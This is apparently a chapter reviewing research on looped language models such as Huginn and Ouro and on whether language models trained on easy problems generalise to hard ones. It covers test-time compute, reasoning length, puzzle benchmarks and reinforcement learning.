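### A language model with a variable number of iterations

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied these ideas to Huginn, a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs *r* times, and two more layers predict the next token. When *r* = 32, these eight layers have an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

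The internal state starts as random noise and the block has recall, which together encourage the path independence that Anil and colleagues studied. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the number of the current iteration, as Universal Transformers do, but those models could not extrapolate. Running such a block for more iterations than in training gives it numbers it has never seen.

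Huginn was trained on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code. The number of iterations was drawn at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average, but under the sampling formula roughly one in 20 was above 64. To save memory, training computed gradients through only the last eight iterations.

Training does not guarantee that a model will use its iterations. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore its previous state, so 32 iterations predicted text no better than one. A different arrangement of the rescaling steps and a much lower learning rate fixed this.

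The finished model became more accurate as it ran for longer. The table shows three sets of multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25 per cent. ARC-Easy and SciQ are about science, and MMLU covers many academic subjects:

| Iterations | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
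| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

Accuracy on SciQ levels off by about 16 iterations, while accuracy on MMLU rises above guessing only at that point. Geiping and colleagues give conflicting results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. In their table, accuracy rises from 48.7 per cent at 16 iterations to 65.2 per cent at 32, but they also report that it is close to its peak after eight. The rows of the table may use different scoring methods.

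The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from zero with one iteration to 42.1 per cent with 32. The model also wrote out its working, which gave it extra computation beyond the iterations. Another version reached 47.2 per cent with 64 iterations, but it used weights averaged over the later part of training, which may account for some of the improvement.

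These gains fall within the range of iterations used in training, where even 64 iterations were not unusual. Nobody sorted the training text by difficulty, so we can't tell whether the test questions were harder than what the model had seen. Huginn is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn to use more iterations, but it hardly tests easy-to-hard generalisation. Huginn also scores close to chance on competition mathematics and a harder version of MMLU, which *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore leaves out of its tests of the model with 32 iterations.

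The model seems to need more iterations when the prompt contains more information, even if the question is the same. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after eight to 12 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

To see how much looping contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model of the same size that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, it solved 2.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 10.2 per cent. This shows that repeating layers helps. But the looped model also did far more computation for every token, and a larger ordinary model might have done better with the same computation.

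Comparisons with other models suggest that looping saves parameters but not computation. Training Huginn took almost as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, yet on most general tests it was roughly level with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion. It did much better than OLMo-7B at mathematics, though its training data favoured mathematics and code. Geiping and colleagues think that Huginn's small number of parameters limits how many facts it can store. On one set of science questions, adding a relevant fact to each question raised Huginn's accuracy from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because all nine ordinary models in the comparison also improved, two of them by more.

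Huginn can also stop iterating on a token once its predicted probabilities barely change from one iteration to the next. When Geiping and colleagues applied this rule, the model's score on a test of conversation fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. It ran for about 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of iterations is not a simple measure of difficulty. On chains of facts, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* found that this rule often stopped the model too soon, because a prediction can stay the same for a while when the model is still uncertain. Results improved when the model also had to be fairly confident before stopping.

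It is not clear what Huginn does during its iterations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* cites a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's internal states. Another 2025 study, by Du and colleagues, found measurable differences between the states that led to right and wrong answers. Such differences could help detect mistakes without showing that the model reasons in steps.

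### Ouro and the cost of looping

Ouro, a looped language model that Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses far fewer iterations. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* describes a design with four passes and a "stick-breaking" rule for combining them. Such a rule generally gives each pass a share of the weight left over from earlier passes. If every pass before the last takes half of what remains, the four weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

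According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Huginn and Ouro often do better than larger ordinary models on popular benchmarks. This supports the claim that looping saves parameters, but it doesn't show whether Ouro would solve harder problems if it ran for a fifth or sixth pass.

Looping a block saves parameters, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra iteration adds another pass through the block, and that the passes have to run one after another, which causes delay. A standard implementation also stores separate attention data for each iteration, so running the block 32 times takes 32 times as much of this memory as running it once. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory by letting later iterations overwrite the data from earlier ones. Keeping the data from only four iterations did not lower Huginn's conversation score, but overwriting data does not remove the delay from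 running the passes in sequence.

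## Language models trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones

Researchers train maze networks from scratch, so if they use only 9×9 mazes, they know the network has had no training on larger ones. They can rarely rule out hard problems in a language model's training data. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and that text probably includes difficult problems and their solutions. An experimenter who then trains the model on easy questions controls only a small final stage of its training. If the model does well on hard questions, it may be using what it learned in pretraining, or even recalling the answers.

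Most language models do more computation on a problem by writing out their reasoning before they answer, although some, such as Huginn, repeat a block of layers.

### Training on easy questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses on hard questions when it learns from easy questions rather than hard ones. They mainly used the pretrained model Llama-2 70B. They put eight or ten solved questions in its prompt, fine-tuned it on 160 solved questions, or trained a linear classifier on its internal states.

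They defined difficulty in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard the question was for smaller language models. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to 11. The seven measures agreed poorly, but the model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on each of them.

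To compare easy and hard training data, they tested every version of the model on hard questions and calculated

share recovered = (*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*)

where *E* is the accuracy after easy examples, *H* the accuracy after hard examples and *U* the accuracy with no examples. If these were 56, 60 and 40 per cent, easy examples would recover 16 of the 20 points, or 80 per cent. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2 70B recovered between 70 and 100 per cent on all six human measures. The share fell when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college science and mathematics, it was 74 per cent with eighth-grade questions and 57 per cent with third-grade ones.

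Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since ten third-grade questions can't teach it college physics. They used trivially simple questions in the same format to check whether the examples merely demonstrate the format of the answers. Accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were, so the examples do more than demonstrate the format. But they could not rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained model may need few hard examples, but not that it learned to solve hard problems from easy ones.

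This result matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check. Hase and colleagues point out that even people with doctorates can get as many as 40 per cent of specialised physics problems wrong, so their labels would contain many mistakes. If training on easy questions carries over to hard ones, people could label only the questions they can check. This could also save money. When hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy questions usually gave better results on hard questions than spending it on hard ones. However, researchers need correct answers to measure these results, so they can't test the approach directly on questions that nobody can answer.

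### A grader trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues trained one model to write solutions and a second to grade them. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so the grader might cope better than the first model with problems harder than those in training. They trained both models on solved problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH and used only the questions from levels 4 and 5.

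The grader scores the steps of a solution, and in one version the final answer as well, so it can help choose among many attempts at a problem. Suppose a model writes five solutions, of which three give the answer 12 and two give 15. A majority vote picks 12. But if the grader scores the first three at 0.2 each and the other two at 0.9 each, the totals are 0.6 for 12 and 1.8 for 15, so a vote weighted by these scores picks 15. The weighted vote consistently beat a majority vote, by a larger margin on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5 per cent right on a 500-problem test that covered all five levels.

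The grader can also guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Because the grader supplies the reward, the model can practise on hard problems without known answers. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
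| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, no grader | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The model's final score was 34.0 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for the best earlier model trained with reinforcement learning on all five levels. But nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test had 262 hard problems, and the model solved 39 of them before reinforcement learning and 42 after it. With a different set of training solutions, the number rose from 32 to 39. The weighted vote is better evidence that the grader works on hard problems.

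Sun and colleagues also found some support in programming. They trained a grader on introductory exercises and used it to choose the best of 16 programs. A 34-billion-parameter model then fully solved 10.7 per cent of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0 per cent when it wrote a single program. On competition problems, it solved three out of 100, up from one.

A grader can also give high scores to wrong solutions that look right. Sun and colleagues suspect this is why voting worked better than picking the highest-scoring solution. The risk is greater on tasks that people can't check, because nobody would notice the grader's mistakes.

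### Re-tests across levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by what language models get wrong. They collected published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. They then used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that

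P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

fits the results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent.

Difficulty for models was only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. Its correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. A training set that is easy by human standards may therefore contain many questions that are hard for models.

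Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with the next few groups but not with the harder half. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

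Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation. This is convincing for fine-tuning across wide gaps in difficulty, and it fits the fall to 57 per cent that Hase and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left for easy examples to bring out. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning hardly helped at any level of difficulty. Some groups were also small. GSM8K provided about 132 questions per group, so five more correct answers would raise accuracy by almost four percentage points. Kordi and colleagues also did not test graders or reinforcement learning.

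Later studies suggest reinforcement learning generalises better to harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on planning problems whose graphs had at most 14 vertices and edges in total. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning improved results on larger problems, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

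Including hard problems in training can lower accuracy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.0 per cent of level 4 MATH problems right after GRPO on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9 per cent after GRPO on all five levels. Training on an equally small random selection of problems gave worse results than training on the full set, so the smaller amount of training does not explain the advantage. A likely reason is that a small model rarely solves a hard problem and so rarely gets a reward to learn from.

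*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that very easy data leave a gap that more data of the same kind can't close, and that the best level of difficulty rises with the strength of the pretrained model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a stronger one generally did worse on sets of only very easy or only very hard problems than on a varied mixture. The early optimism therefore holds best when the test problems are only moderately harder than the training problems, and for small models that would learn little from hard problems.

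### Written reasoning as extra computation

A language model runs all its layers once for each token it writes, and that token then becomes part of its input, so writing out its reasoning lets it perform more computation steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning would allow Gemma 3 27B up to about 11.7 million sequential steps. A recurrent block passes its whole internal state to the next iteration, whereas in written reasoning the last layers can influence the next pass only through the token they produce.

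Reasoning models are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, usually with reinforcement learning. They can write more when a problem needs more steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested this with tasks such as finding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token use grew in proportion to the list's length. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, it did not write more for longer lists.

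This design gives good evidence that the models need the extra tokens, because the task stays the same while its size changes. Comparisons between different sets of questions are harder to interpret. In *General365* (2026), top models often needed fewer than 2,000 tokens on an older reasoning test, but GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-3-Pro averaged more than 13,000 on a new, harder one. The two tests' questions differed in kind as well as difficulty, and o3-mini wrote more than 18,000 tokens but got fewer answers right.

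The number of tokens also doesn't measure what a model does with them. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tracked the internal states of models as they wrote and found differences between easy and hard problems even after correcting for length. These differences distinguished reasoning models from otherwise similar models most clearly in programming.

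Written reasoning does not always help with longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge whether logical statements were true. The training statements had proofs up to a fixed length, and the test statements needed longer ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well on some sets of problems, but on narrow sets with deep proofs they did worse than models that answered directly. The researchers suggest that deep proofs expose the models' weaknesses in handling long texts. Because the researchers controlled the proof lengths used in training, the study is closer to the maze experiments than most work on language models is.

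### Puzzles that grow step by step

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

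On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they failed. They then began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving the reasoning models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

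Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that Shojaee and colleagues had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states the general limit that a boat holding *k* people, where *k* ≤ 3, can carry at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, and counted every answer as a failure.

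In a revised version, they removed these puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that most failures came before the limit, but suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. He cites outputs in which a model produced that explanation.

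He also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but from too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing the program is a different ability from working through the solution, because a model can know a method without being able to carry it out reliably. The program is also a standard exercise that models have probably seen in training.

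Small errors could explain much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right 99.3 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake would solve 41 per cent of puzzles with seven disks, 17 per cent with eight and 3 per cent with nine. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent with eight disks and failed at nine. Shojaee and colleagues object that it also failed when they made it always choose the most probable token, but a model can still make mistakes when it chooses tokens this way. Accumulated errors are a poor explanation for the failures in River Crossing, where the solutions are short. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training, which would mean that a puzzle's difficulty for a language model does not depend on size alone.

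*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5 with 21 logic puzzles. The table shows how many of five attempts it solved for three of them, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Up | 5 (1,657) | 5 (7,587) | 5 (16,346) | 0 (29,066) |
| Mosaic | 5 (1,206) | 5 (3,708) | 4 (21,926) | 0 (8,904) |
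| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

GPT-5 also wrote less on the hardest Mosaic and Galaxies puzzles, but not on Light Up, so stopping early is not the only way it fails. Newer models may fail at larger sizes or not at all. Tests like these can find the size at which a given model fails. But nobody outside the companies knows which puzzle sizes were in the training data, so success on a large puzzle does not prove easy-to-hard generalisation.

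### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

If a model solves harder problems after reinforcement learning, it may have gained an ability or become more reliable at using one it already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. When it always chose the most probable token, the model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model then tried each of these problems 64 times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities. It was right on 23.5 per cent of the attempts and solved all 29 problems at least once.

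So the original model could already solve these problems, and reinforcement learning made it do so reliably. In short training runs, most of the improvement came from better-formatted solutions. Longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself. This design works even when the pretraining data are unknown, because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Sampling many attempts to test whether a model already had an ability works less well on very hard problems. A model that succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. With 64 attempts, that is 47 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, but only 6 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. Failure in 64 attempts is therefore weak evidence that the ability was missing. And if a model needs a million attempts to solve a problem once, saying that it already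 had the ability means little. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning.

Synthetic tasks can give stronger evidence of new ability, because they are less likely to appear in a model's pretraining data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used reinforcement learning in stages to bring a model to a 100 per cent pass rate on one family of such tasks. Training on easy problems alone has had smaller effects. In *OMEGA* (2025), which grades mathematics problems from level 1 to level 5, reinforcement learning on levels 1 and 2 consistently improved results on level 3, but the gains then plateaued. In one comparison, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3 per cent.

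Training on easy problems can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *QuestA* (2025) trained a model on about 4,000 problems that it already tended to solve, and found that the model then solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. The researchers think the model had settled on familiar methods and stopped exploring others. Training on about 4,000 hard problems avoided this but was much slower, because the model rarely earned a reward.
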